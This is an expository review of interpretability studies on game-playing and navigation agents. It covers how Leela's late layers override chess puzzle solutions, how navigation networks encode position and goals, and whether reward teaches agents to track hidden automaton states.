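Suppose a layer assigns a probability of 75 per cent to a move that raises the king-safety score by 20 points and 25 per cent to one that lowers it by 40. The layer's preference for king safety is the expected change in the score, 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5. If a later layer assigns the same moves 90 and 10 per cent, the preference rises to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 14.

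Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers put more weight on threatening the opponent and exposing the opponent's king, while the late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This measures which moves a layer favours, whereas a probe would test whether its activations encode king safety. It also covers only one move ahead and relies on Stockfish's definitions, which may not match anything in the network.

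### Steering against it

If this shift causes the network to drop its solutions, reversing it should bring them back. For each Stockfish term, the researchers calculated which small change to a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's preference for that term. They averaged the answer over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares to get one direction v of length 1. The edit was

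h′ = h + αnv

where n is the average length of the layer's activations and α sets the strength. A negative α makes the network care less about the term. No puzzles went into computing the directions, though the researchers used the general puzzle set to choose the layer, term and strength.

The best edit reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. It recovered 71.7 per cent of 8,595 forgotten puzzles not used to select it. In the general set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. Edits along random directions did much worse, even with the best strength chosen for each.

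This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the edit probably did more than stop the network from overriding solutions it had already found. The edit applies the same vector to every square, and that vector is half as long as a typical set of activations. With the edit, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in which no layer had ranked the solution first. By the paper's figures, these account for nearly half of the 519 gains. The edit seems to make the network play more boldly in general, which helps in puzzles because the solution is so often a capture, check or sacrifice.

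The researchers considered a version of this objection, that the direction might simply favour certain types of move. They measured how well each of 31 Stockfish terms picks out captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that do this well tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles at layer 13. But move type explains only part of the effect, because three of the four safety terms worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted.

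An edit at layer 2 gives more specific evidence of an override. It favoured attacking the opponent's king and worked almost as well overall, although it made the network fail 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the forgotten puzzles that the edit recovered, the correct move's probability hardly changed in the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in that move's log odds came in the final layer. The edit therefore worked mainly by stopping the final layer from lowering the correct move's probability, rather than by helping the network find the move.

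### Was the training target wrong?

When the researchers ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle, its top move was the solution in 99.4 per cent of them. The network learned to predict this search, so it would have learned to play those solutions if the positions had come up in training. The search's own mistakes therefore don't explain the network's failures on these puzzles, which are errors by the standard it was trained on.

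The last layer is still useful. In the two sets of puzzles, it displaced a correct move from first place about 3,800 times and promoted one to first place about 5,500 times. These counts depend on how the researchers selected the puzzles, but the tournament also indicates that Leela would be a much weaker player without the last layer.

### A known answer or a rejected candidate?

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network computes the correct solution but does not use it. "Solution" may be slightly too strong. The lens shows which move the network would rank first if it stopped at a given layer, but the network continues past that layer, and nothing marks the move as its answer. The correct move still ranked first at layer 13 in only 43.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles. In the others, it had dropped from first place earlier, sometimes perhaps before much look-ahead had taken place.

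Cruz also found signs that Leela considers several lines at once. If so, the winning move in a forgotten puzzle is a candidate that the network calculated correctly, but later layers rank another move higher. In many of these puzzles, information about the third move affected the network's assessment of the first, so the network registered the follow-up and wasn't just making a lucky guess. It's much less clear whether it registered that the line wins. Patching the third move can show that the network used it, but not that any activation represents "this is mate" or "this is the best move". One test would be to find a signal that separates winning sacrifices from similar unsound ones, then check whether it is present in forgotten puzzles and still has the right value when the final layer lowers the move's ranking.

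### A goal, a habit or a sensible prior?

The policy favours kinds of moves that are usually safe, even in positions where they aren't, so its preference for them is probably not a goal in a strong sense. A player aiming for safety would take the forced mate, because it ends the game at once. In the example, the network retreats its queen instead, and its value output then gives it a 98.9 per cent chance of losing.

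The researchers call the preference a prior, meaning an expectation that is right on average over the training games. This is plausible because most moves that give up a queen are bad, so a network that cannot calculate everything should tend to rate them low. But a good prior should also give way when calculation shows that a sacrifice works, and here it often doesn't. The preference is as rigid as a habit in that respect, though it could still have originated as a prior. Having the steered network play full games would help show how sensible the preference is. If the network lost more often with steering than without it, the preference would be useful overall. Nobody has yet traced how the last layers implement it.

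The activations suggest that the network represented the mate even though it played the retreat to c8, and the value output is evidence against the explanation that it rates keeping its queen above winning. But most of Leela's failures in the general set were not forgotten puzzles. In about 700 of them, no layer ranked the solution first, and a reasonable explanation is that the network simply failed to find the move.

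The complete program also behaves differently from the network alone. When Leela could search eight positions, it played the solution's first move in 53.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and that rose to 97.8 per cent with 800 positions. The search tries the move, the value output gives the resulting position a high score, and the low probability the policy gave the move then matters less. The policy's preference for another move is poor evidence of the whole system's goal, because a little more computation usually removes it.

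## How do navigation agents encode where they are?

The maze, Sokoban and chess networks receive the whole board at once, so their input already shows where everything is. An agent with a first-person view sees only part of its surroundings, and two corridors may look the same. It may have to combine its current view with a memory of its own movements to work out where it is.

An *allocentric* code describes a place relative to the environment, such as three metres north of the starting point. An *egocentric* code describes it relative to the agent's own position and heading, such as three metres to the left. If a landmark is Δx metres east and Δy metres north of the agent, and θ is the agent's heading measured anticlockwise from east, then

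ahead = Δx cos θ + Δy sin θ

left = −Δx sin θ + Δy cos θ

A lamp three metres to the north is straight ahead of an agent facing north and three metres to the left of one facing east. Converting compass directions to directions relative to the agent requires multiplying distances by functions of the heading, which a linear probe generally can't do.

### Tuning maps and decoders

Researchers study navigation agents with methods borrowed from the study of animals. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes place cells as neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region, that fire at specific locations. Head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a particular way. In a neural network, a *place-like unit* is a single activation that is high in one part of the environment whichever way the agent faces. A *heading-tuned unit* is a single activation that depends on the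 agent's heading.

Researchers find such units by drawing a tuning map for each unit. In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) placed an agent at every point of a 25×25 grid, facing each of six directions, and recorded the unit's activation. They counted a unit as place-like if it was active in less than half of the room and the centre of that area moved by no more than 5 per cent of the room's size when the heading changed.

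The other method is to train a probe, which this field usually calls a decoder, on a whole layer. The two methods can disagree. Suppose one unit's activation rises steadily from west to east and another's from south to north. Neither is place-like, but a linear decoder can recover the agent's exact position from the pair. Or a layer might have several place-like units that all respond to the same corner, so a decoder would do badly everywhere else.

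### Position in first-person mazes

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents in three-dimensional mazes with fixed layouts. An agent earned 1 or 2 points for collecting fruit and 10 for reaching the goal, after which it restarted at a random place and had to find the goal again. The goal stayed in one place in some mazes and moved every episode in others. A linear decoder then predicted which square the agent was in, out of 50 in the small mazes, 135 in the large ones and 77 in an I-shaped maze. The table shows the decoder's accuracy for the highest-scoring agent of each design.

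| Maze | No memory | Simple memory | Larger memory, trained to predict depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Small, random goal | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large, random goal | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-shaped, random goal | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

In the small maze with random goals, the decoder identified the best agent's position correctly 85.5 per cent of the time, and the simpler agents' positions about half the time. Memory may not fully explain this difference, because the best agent also received its own velocity, last action and last reward as inputs. The decoder's uncertainty jumped after each restart and then shrank as the agent looked around, which is better evidence that the agent worked out its position over time.

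The agent with the 64.3 per cent result had no memory, so it could not keep track of its movements. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that its image-processing layers had memorized the fixed maze. However, the agent may not have learned anything about position, because if most squares look different, a decoder can learn which view belongs to which square from any network that preserves enough of the picture. Testing a decoder on an untrained network would have shown how much of the 64.3 per cent depended on training.

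The I-shaped maze is a harder test because its opposite branches look almost identical. A decoder that relied only on the current view would often confuse a square with the matching square in the opposite branch. Decoding accuracy was 42.2 per cent for the agent without memory and 87.8 per cent for the agent with simple memory, so the recurrent state of the agent with memory probably carried information about the route it had taken.

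Position was much harder to decode from the agent with the larger memory, yet that agent scored 269 points in this maze, compared with 203 for the one with simple memory. Discussing a similar agent, Mirowski and colleagues suggest that it did not need to know its exact position because the maze is symmetrical. The same moves, such as going straight and then turning left twice, lead to diagonally opposite goals. Low decoding accuracy for position is therefore weak evidence that an agent is lost.

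### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) gave their agents no visual input. The agents had to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step they received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start. Decoding their position would show nothing, since it was in the input, so the interesting question is whether they remembered where the walls were.

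The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in houses they had never been in. Without memory they almost always failed, and their performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps. They mostly followed walls. They had no collision sensor either, but a linear probe on their recurrent state detected collisions with 98 per cent accuracy, and 10 of the 3,072 activations were enough for 96 per cent. An agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and travels less than the usual distance.

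To test whether the agents' memories contained a map, the researchers trained a neural network decoder to predict, from an agent's final memory, the free floor space within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each prediction by dividing the area that the predicted and true free space shared by the total area they covered. The average was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained agents moved along the same paths. The decoder also relied on typical house layouts. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

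In a more direct test, a second blind agent began the same journey with the first agent's final memory. Agents were scored on success, weighted by how close their route was to the shortest possible one. The first agent scored 62.9 per cent and the second 85.0 per cent, often by cutting out the first agent's detours. Second agents that started with a blank memory or one from an untrained network are a fairer comparison, and they scored only 13 points less than the one given the first agent's memory. The transferred memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start.

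This is good evidence that the memory contains usable information about the layout. It doesn't quite show that the first agent used that information in the same way, because the researchers trained the second agent to read other agents' memories.

The memory was also selective, as a decoder that reconstructed the agent's earlier positions made larger errors for detours than for the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, although these agents take much shorter routes than blind agents. They think sight makes simpler solutions available, since an agent that can see a wall has less reason to remember it.

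### How the task and the actions shape the code

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng compared two tasks in a square room with coloured walls. In one, the goal was unmarked but always in the same place. In the other, a red cylinder marked a goal that moved every ten trials. Some agents moved in compass directions, such as north-east, while others could only go forward or turn left or right. The table shows which units developed in the layer before the output.

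| Task | Compass actions | Forward and turning actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked goal in a fixed place | Place-like units covering the room | No place-like units |
| Marked goal that moves | Few place-like units and few egocentric ones | Mostly egocentric units |

The egocentric units responded when the cylinder was at a particular distance and angle from the agent. Agents that could use both sets of actions came to prefer compass actions for the unmarked goal and turning actions for the marked one.

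Agents learned to find the unmarked goal about equally fast with either set of actions, so no one could have told from learning speed which agents had place-like units. But agents with turning actions did worse when they started from new places, especially in larger rooms, perhaps because they had memorized what to do for each view. They could still have encoded their position across many units.

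Unlike these agents, which had no memory, the small agents in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) were recurrent. They were trained on a version of a classic rodent experiment, in which they had to find an invisible platform in the south-east corner of a square arena, usually with a single poster on the north wall as a landmark. The researchers scored each unit on how localized its activity was within the arena and how strongly it favoured one heading. They also sorted the agents' routes into strategies, such as going directly to the platform, checking a corner first or circling the arena. Agents with higher scores navigated directly more often, and the heading score predicted this better than the location score. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that heading matters more because the platform never moves, so it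 helps just to be able to head south-east.

However, the link may run the other way, from the agent's route to the scores. These maps come from the agents' own journeys, and agents that circled the arena often had ring-shaped maps. The published formula for the map's value at a point xᵢ is

aᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ zⱼ exp(−d(xᵢ, yⱼ)/20)

where zⱼ is the unit's activation at step j, yⱼ is the agent's position, d is distance and N is the total number of steps. The sum isn't divided by how much time the agent spent near that point. Suppose a unit's activation is always 1. Its map would then simply show where the agent spent its time. The heading maps use the same formula, so an agent that mostly faces south-east could get a high heading score even from a unit that carries no information about heading. Placing the agent at every point and heading, as Vijayabaskaran and Cheng did, avoids this problem.

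### Fifty steps into the past and future

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents in ForageWorld, a survival game based on Craftax. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators while seeing only a 9×11-square window of a 96×96 arena, whose layout changes every episode. Linear decoders could use the agent's current recurrent state to predict its position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They could not reliably predict the same positions relative to the agent itself.

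Smooth movement could explain much of this result, which the paper presents as evidence of memory and planning. An agent that moves one square in a random direction at every step has no plan, but after 100 steps it's typically only 10 squares from where it was, because the average squared distance equals the number of steps. If its positions are spread evenly over the arena, their average squared distance from the centre is about 1,536. Ignoring the arena's edges, a decoder that always outputs the current position would therefore get an r² of about 1 − 100/1,536 = 0.93 for the position 100 steps away.

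A real agent moves with more purpose and gets further, which would lower that figure. But the ForageWorld agents spent about a quarter of their steps asleep, when they cannot move. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the decoder's errors with a baseline based on the agent's average displacement, which reflects how far it tends to move but not in which direction. A stronger baseline would use the agent's true current position, heading and last few moves. If adding the recurrent state to this baseline improved the predictions, that would be evidence that the state contains information about the route.

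The decoders' failure to predict future position in egocentric coordinates fits the simpler explanation that the network encodes only the agent's current position. Current position is enough to predict roughly where in the arena the agent will be, but not how far or in which direction it will move. However, the decoders were linear, so they could also have failed because converting to egocentric coordinates requires multiplication.

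Besides earning reward, these agents had to output their position relative to the start, and training penalized the squared error. When agents were trained without this task, decoding fell to chance. They also did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones, so position information seems to be useful in large arenas. But reward alone did not lead the network to encode position in a form that a linear decoder could read.

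The researchers trained each decoder on the first 75 per cent of an episode and tested it on the rest. Every test arena therefore also appeared in the training data, although a single decoder used for many arenas is less able to rely on the landmarks of any one.

### Place-like units in networks that never navigate

A more general objection is that place-like units, and even accurate decoding of position, may have little to do with navigation. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love showed views of a virtual laboratory to networks designed to recognize objects in photographs. Linear decoders recovered the viewer's position, heading and distance to the nearest wall, even at locations the decoders had not been trained on. The decoders also worked on networks with random weights. Many units met standard criteria for place cells, head-direction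 cells or border cells (which respond near walls).

The researchers then removed the most place-like units and trained a new decoder on the rest. The new decoder was nearly as accurate as the original, and removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a similar effect. Place-like units may not matter most even in a network trained to work out its location. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses about how the brain solves hard navigation problems* (2016) found that the units with the strongest influence on the output tended to be less selective for place.

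*Time Makes Space* (2024) describes a network that developed place-like units while encoding sensory experience during movement, without a goal or reward to seek. In typical runs, about 80 per cent of its active hidden units scored above 5 on a measure of spatial information, compared with 0.29 for its inputs.

Peer reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* pointed out that few of the units responded to a place regardless of heading. Most depended on both place and heading, so they may have been responding to a particular view of a wall. One reviewer also noted that it isn't surprising if a linear decoder can recover position from many weakly tuned units. The most important objection is that nobody removed the units from a network while it was navigating. If a new decoder trained without those units still works, the remaining units also contain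 position information, but the network might still have been using the removed ones.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng tested how much the agent relied on different types of unit by adding noise to them while it searched for the unmarked goal with compass actions. Noise in place-like units reduced its success the most, whether they disturbed one unit or all units of that type. This is fairly good evidence that the agent used these units, but the layer had only 50 units, and a larger network might have had more units encoding the same information.

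Their other results also suggest that images alone don't guarantee place-like units, at least by their stricter definition. These units appeared slowly during training, and they did not appear at all when the agent had turning actions, even though the room and the unmarked goal were the same.

Luo, Mok and Love told the reviewers that they meant their networks as a null hypothesis that anyone claiming a special role for such units should first rule out, not as a model of the brain. They seem to be right on this narrower point. The objection is a serious problem for results like the 64.3 per cent from the agent without memory, because the view alone may identify the place. It is a much weaker objection to the maps in blind agents, because those agents received no images and their untrained counterparts produced memories no more useful than blank ones.

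## How do navigation agents encode where the goal lies?

An agent can follow a good route to a goal without encoding where the goal is. Its activations may encode the goal's position on the map, the goal's distance and direction from the agent (together called a *goal vector*), or only the next good action. Researchers can easily mistake evidence for one of these codes as evidence for another.

### From two positions to a direction

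Suppose an agent is at column 2, row 2 of an open grid and the goal is at column 5, row 6, with columns numbered eastward and rows northward. Subtracting the agent's position from the goal's gives the displacement:

(5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

The goal is three squares east and four squares north of the agent. Its straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its direction is arctan2(4, 3), or about 53° anticlockwise from east. If the agent faces north, its heading is 90°, so the goal is at 53° − 90° = −37° relative to that heading, or 37° to the agent's right.

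If a network encodes the agent's position and the goal's position as plain numbers, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and decode the displacement, even if the network never combines them. The goal's angle relative to the agent's heading can't be computed with a weighted sum, so decoding it with a linear probe is better evidence that the network has computed a goal vector.

If the goal never moves, the displacement from the agent to the goal is a constant minus the agent's position. A linear probe could then decode this displacement from any network that encodes the agent's position, even if the network doesn't encode the goal's location. Experiments that test whether a network encodes the goal's location therefore need to vary that location.

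Now suppose walls block the agent to the north, east and south. The next good action is to go west, away from the goal. The walls alone determine this action, so a probe could decode it from a network that represents neither the agent's position nor the goal's.

A probe for goal direction can also succeed by decoding the next action. Suppose an agent in an open grid always moves north, south, east or west, whichever is closest to the goal's direction. If it is about to go north, the goal must be within 45° of north. With goal directions spread evenly, a probe that detected only the move would be off by 22.5° on average. To rule this out, researchers can test the probe in mazes where the best route first leads away from the goal.

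### Directions in city streets

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on Google Street View images of London, Paris and New York. An agent had to get within 100 metres of a goal up to several kilometres away, and then received a new one. It saw one image at a time and received a description of the goal based on the goal's distances from fixed landmarks. This description gave the goal's position in the city but not its direction from the agent.

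In the main design, one recurrent network received the goal description and the visual features. It passed 64 numbers to a second recurrent network, which chose the actions and never received the goal description. The researchers hoped the first network would turn the goal's position into directions for the second. To test this, they trained a small neural network to decode the goal's direction relative to the agent from the first network's 256 hidden units. Its average error was about 60°, compared with 90° for random guesses.

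This is weak evidence for a goal vector. An error of 60° is large, and random guessing is too easy a baseline, because a competent agent usually travels roughly towards its goal. If the goal were equally likely to be anywhere within 120° of the agent's heading, a decoder that always output "straight ahead" would also have an average error of 60°. The decoder was also nonlinear, so it could have computed the direction itself by combining the goal's position, which was in the input, with the agent's heading, which the researchers had trained the network to predict. They conclude only that the network carries some information about the goal's direction, without a regular system of coordinates.

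The agents' behaviour is more informative. An agent trained without the goal description learned to run in widening circles and earned much less reward, so the ordinary agent must have been using the description. Mirowski and colleagues also excluded a quarter of the possible goals from training and then tested the agent on them. It missed 11 per cent of these goals when the excluded areas were about 250 metres across, and 38 per cent when they were about a kilometre across. But it covered half the distance to them in a similar number of steps, 229 and 243. The agent seems to have had rough information about where unfamiliar goals were, enough to approach them but often not to find them. That information could be an approximate position, an approximate direction or a set of learned routes.

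The direction of the goal is also hard to separate from the direction of the route in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025). The recurrent agent saw only a 3×3 window of each 10×10 maze and reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes. Li and Liu turned its paths into images and looked for combinations of hidden activations that varied with combinations of pixels. The ten strongest pairs each had a correlation above 0.8, and disturbing the activations involved doubled the length of the agent's paths and halved its success. The agent's memory therefore carries information that matters for its route, but because a path usually leads towards the goal, the correlations don't show that the agent encodes the goal's direction separately from the path it has chosen.

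### Grid-like units and a remembered goal

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when the animal is at locations that form a hexagonal pattern across its environment. Many neuroscientists think animals use them to work out the direct route to a remembered place. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, built an agent to test this idea.

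One part of the agent, a recurrent network, learned from correct answers instead of reward. It received the agent's speed and rate of turning, and had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, which the researchers calculated from the true position and heading. In an earlier experiment without any goal, 129 of the 512 units in one layer (25.2 per cent) became grid-like. When the researchers put a similar network into the agent, 21.4 per cent of that layer's units were grid-like. Because the researchers trained the network to encode position, finding the agent's position in these activations is weak evidence of what an agent learns from reward.

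A second recurrent network, trained with reward, chose the agent's actions. It received the layer's current activations and a saved copy of the layer's activations from the last time the agent reached the goal. The second network was not trained to output the goal's distance or direction, but its inputs encoded the agent's position and the goal's position, which it needed to calculate them.

A ridge regression predicted the distance and compass direction to the goal from this second network's activity. The test took place soon after the agent had found the goal and restarted somewhere else, when it might remember the goal but had not yet learned a route from its new starting point. In a square arena, the correlation between decoded and true values was higher than in an agent that received simulated place-cell activity instead, by 0.17 for distance and 0.22 for direction. In mazes with several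 rooms, it was higher by 0.44 for distance and 0.52 for direction. Agents whose goal distance and direction were harder to decode also performed worse, but in individual episodes the decoding error was only weakly related to how accurately the agent then approached the goal (a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude).

The strongest evidence came from replacing the saved goal code with the code for another location. The agent went straight to that location and circled it, although there was no goal there. So the agent uses the saved code to determine where to go, but the test doesn't show that the second network calculates distance and direction as separate steps.

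The evidence that the grid-like units are especially important is weaker. When Banino and colleagues silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units in the goal code, the agent's average score was 126.1, compared with 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter and 151.7 when they silenced the same number of patchy but non-grid units. They describe the effect as relatively mild and note that the agents had trained with incomplete goal codes, which may have taught them to cope with the loss.

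Grid-like units appeared only when training included dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer's units at each time step, or a similar constraint. Their presence therefore can't be a general sign that a network tracks its position or a goal.

### Choosing a direction or a neighbour

In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025) trained agents that could move in two ways, which makes it easier to separate a goal vector from a good next step. Each square of an 8×8 grid held a different object, and the objects changed places in every trial. At each step, an agent could choose either a direction, such as left, or an object on a neighbouring square. Both kinds of action led to the same squares.

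A goal vector helps an agent choose a direction, but an agent next to the goal can choose the goal object without working out which way it lies. Accordingly, the trained agents chose directions on 73.2 per cent of steps when both kinds of action were available, but preferred objects when they were next to the goal or a known landmark.

The agents received noisy coordinates for the goal at every step, but received coordinates for their own square only when it was a landmark. On other squares, they could work out their position from the direction of their last move and the coordinates of neighbouring landmarks, which they also received. Decoding the goal's position therefore shows mainly that the network kept part of its input, but decoding the agent's own position away from landmarks shows that the network combined information over time.

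In each of 20 agents, Lan and colleagues measured how well the activation of each of the 100 recurrent units predicted the network's scores for the eight possible actions. They called the units that best predicted the scores for directions "vector" units, and those that best predicted the scores for objects "transition" units. The units that predicted both least well formed a control group. The paper gives the size of each group as 10 in some places and 20 in others.

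They then set each group's activations to zero and measured how many extra steps the agents needed. The table compares these lesions. Here t is the average difference between two lesions across the 20 agents, divided by its standard error, so values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Actions allowed | More damaging lesion | Less damaging lesion | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions only | Vector units | Transition units | 5.12 |
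| Directions only | Vector units | Control units | 10.31 |
| Objects only | Transition units | Vector units | 9.27 |
| Objects only | Transition units | Control units | 7.27 |
| Both | Vector units | Control units | 12.76 |
| Both | Transition units | Control units | 5.23 |

When both kinds of action were available, removing vector units made the agents choose directions less often, and removing transition units made them choose objects less often. This is good evidence that the two ways of moving depend partly on different units. But the researchers selected the units for their relationship to the action scores, which makes the result less surprising. A unit that only encoded "about to go left" could count as a vector unit, and removing it would impair an agent that had to choose directions.

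With linear probes, the agent's own position and the goal's position were both easier to decode from the vector units than from the transition units. The transition units were better for decoding whether the agent was next to a landmark or the goal. The vector units therefore contain the two positions needed for a goal vector, but these probes don't show that the network subtracts one from the other. Probing for the goal's direction while holding the next action constant would be a better test.

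These agents showed no strong evidence of grid-like units, even though they relied heavily on directions. This result supports the criticism that such units come from particular design choices. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because these agents received the goal as coordinates and had less need to develop a code for it.

### When the goal vector is an input

*A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2026) gave its agent the distance to an unmarked goal, the goal's compass direction and the agent's own heading at each step, along with an image of the room. A probe could therefore decode the goal's distance perfectly from the raw input, whether or not the agent used that distance.

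To find out which inputs the agents used, the researchers removed either the image or the vector after training. They compared two training schedules, with ten agents each. Under the intermittent schedule, one of the two signals was missing for 10 of every 30 trials, and the agents learned to find the goal almost perfectly with either signal alone. Under the continuous schedule, both signals were always available. These agents did well with both signals but reached the goal in only about 39 per cent of trials with the vector alone and 56 per cent with the image alone.

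Either signal was enough to solve the task, but the drop in performance shows that agents with continuous signals normally used both rather than relying entirely on the vector. The drop may overstate how much each signal contributed, since these agents had never encountered a missing signal and part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

Another result shows even more clearly that an agent can ignore a signal in its input. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the goal vector during continuous training, the agents learned to rely on the image. In testing, agents that received only the vector did no better than agents with random weights, even though the vector was accurate again.

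Vijayabaskaran and Cheng also rotated the vector to test what information the agents take from it. When the vector was their only input, the performance of agents trained with intermittent signals fell rapidly as the rotation increased. The locations where their place-like units were active rotated around the goal by almost the same angle as the vector. Giving the agents the correct image as well partly compensated for the misleading vector.

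However, the goal was always in the same place, so the vector also specified the agent's position in the room. An agent could have learned a good move for each location without representing the goal. The rotation of the place-like units fits this explanation, because a rotated vector corresponds to a different location at the same distance from the goal. Moving the goal and updating the vector would help distinguish these possibilities. An agent that follows the goal vector should go to the new location, while an agent that uses the vector only to determine its own position should make systematic mistakes.

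### Goals without distances

Agents can also reach many different goals when the code they receive for each goal contains no distances. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* tested this with simulated robots that learned from fixed sets of recorded journeys through mazes. In one large maze, agents succeeded in 31.9 per cent of trials when the code was a list of random numbers for each goal location, and in 30.0 per cent when it listed exact shortest-path distances from 256 landmarks.

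The random list identified the goal but contained no information about how far away it was. Adding the same kind of random list to the agent's observation of its own location raised success by a further 39.6 percentage points. In this task, making the agent's location easier to distinguish helped much more than giving it accurate distances to the goal.

Each goal kept the same random code throughout training, so the agents could learn what to do for each one. The result therefore doesn't show that they ignored the goal, or that their networks never computed a distance from its code. Swapping the codes of two goals after training would test whether an agent uses them. If the agent then went to the other goal, it must be using the code to choose its destination, even though a probe on the code itself would find no distances.

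## Does earning reward show that an agent tracks facts it cannot see?

An environment is *partially observable* if the agent's current observation leaves out something that matters for its next move. A card player can't see the opponent's hand, and an agent at a fork may have long since passed the sign showing which way to turn. To choose well, the agent has to infer the missing fact from earlier observations and keep it in its recurrent state.

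As with the remembered key discussed earlier, a probe on the current observation has only indirect clues to a fact the agent cannot see, so if a probe on the network's activations clearly beats that baseline, the network has retained some information. *When Does Reward Teach State?* tests whether high reward alone, without a probe, is enough to infer that the agent tracked the fact.

### Steering a machine with a hidden state

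In Allchin's work, an agent tries to steer a finite automaton into an accepting state without seeing the automaton's current state. Each automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and a symbol. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it has control, and how many steps remain. The symbols determine the state exactly, so an agent with a good enough memory could always work it out.

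In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the machine accepts if the number of 1s is even. An agent that has tracked the count can always make it even if it controls the last step. If the environment controls that step, the count ends up even half the time. The best possible success rate is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Allchin divides the success rate by the best achievable rate, 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, so it scores 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67, which a reader might mistake for partial success.

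The same reasoning works for any of the machines, going backwards from the end. If V(q, r) is the best chance of success from state q with r steps left, and c is the probability that the agent has control, then

V(q, r) = c × max V(q′, r−1) + (1 − c) × average V(q′, r−1)

where q′ is the next state, and the maximum and average are over the possible symbols.

Allchin also trains a linear probe to read the state from each agent's activations, and separately trains the same kind of network on the correct states to test whether it can track them. When trained this way, the recurrent network predicts the state perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So if an agent with this network fails to track the state after training on reward, the reason is not a lack of capacity.

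An agent has a *perception gap* if its network could represent the state but the probe cannot recover it well from the trained agent. It has a *planning gap* if the probe can recover the state but the agent still earns little reward. The term "perception" is slightly misleading, because these agents see every symbol but lack a running record of the state those symbols imply.

### What reward taught the agents

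The table compares a weak training algorithm, A2C, with the stronger PPO. In the second task, the machine accepts if the symbols form a binary number divisible by three. The last column shows how much more accurate the probe was than always guessing the most common state.

| Task | Training | Reward | Random play | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A2C | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1 point |
| Parity | PPO | 0.79 | 0.67 | 13 points |
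| Divisible by three | A2C | 0.51 | 0.48 | 2 points |
| Divisible by three | PPO | 0.96 | 0.48 | 34 points |

Agents trained with A2C learned neither to earn reward nor to track the state. Those trained with PPO did better at both, though results on parity varied widely between agents. A successful agent keeps the machine in a few favourable states, so always guessing the most common one is already fairly accurate. A gain of 34 points over that guess is therefore better than it looks. Even agents that Allchin also trained to predict the true state gained only 36 points.

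With five times the training budget, A2C reached a reward of 0.95 on divisibility by three, and the probe's gain rose to 34 points. The longer training changed neither measure on parity. Larger divisors were harder for PPO, whose reward fell from 0.94 for three to 0.46 for eleven.

Better observations can make up for a weak reward signal. Allchin added a symbol to the observations in the divisibility-by-five task that revealed the state on 10 per cent of steps and was random on the rest. Reward rose from 0.50 to 0.90, and the probe's gain rose from 14 to 38 points.

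### Machines that never forget

Parity is difficult even though it has only two states. A machine that accepts numbers ending in 0 also has two states, but each new symbol sets its state outright, so the agent can forget everything before it. In parity, a 1 swaps the two states and a 0 leaves them alone, so every past symbol still matters. A machine like this, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same state, is called a *permutation automaton*.

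Allchin suggests that such machines are hard because random symbols hide the effect of the agent's earlier choices. One random symbol makes the count equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the agent did before it. An early choice can then affect the reward only if the agent controls every remaining step, and with ten steps left the probability of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. This assumes that the agent's later choices don't yet respond to the symbols, as at the start of training. An agent that had begun to track the symbols would get a clearer signal, so the difficulty may be in learning to track them at all.

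To test the link, Allchin classified the 153 randomly generated machines mentioned earlier, which have three to seven states, and then trained five agents on each. In the table, the recovery threshold is 0.5, and high reward means at least 0.85 of the best achievable.

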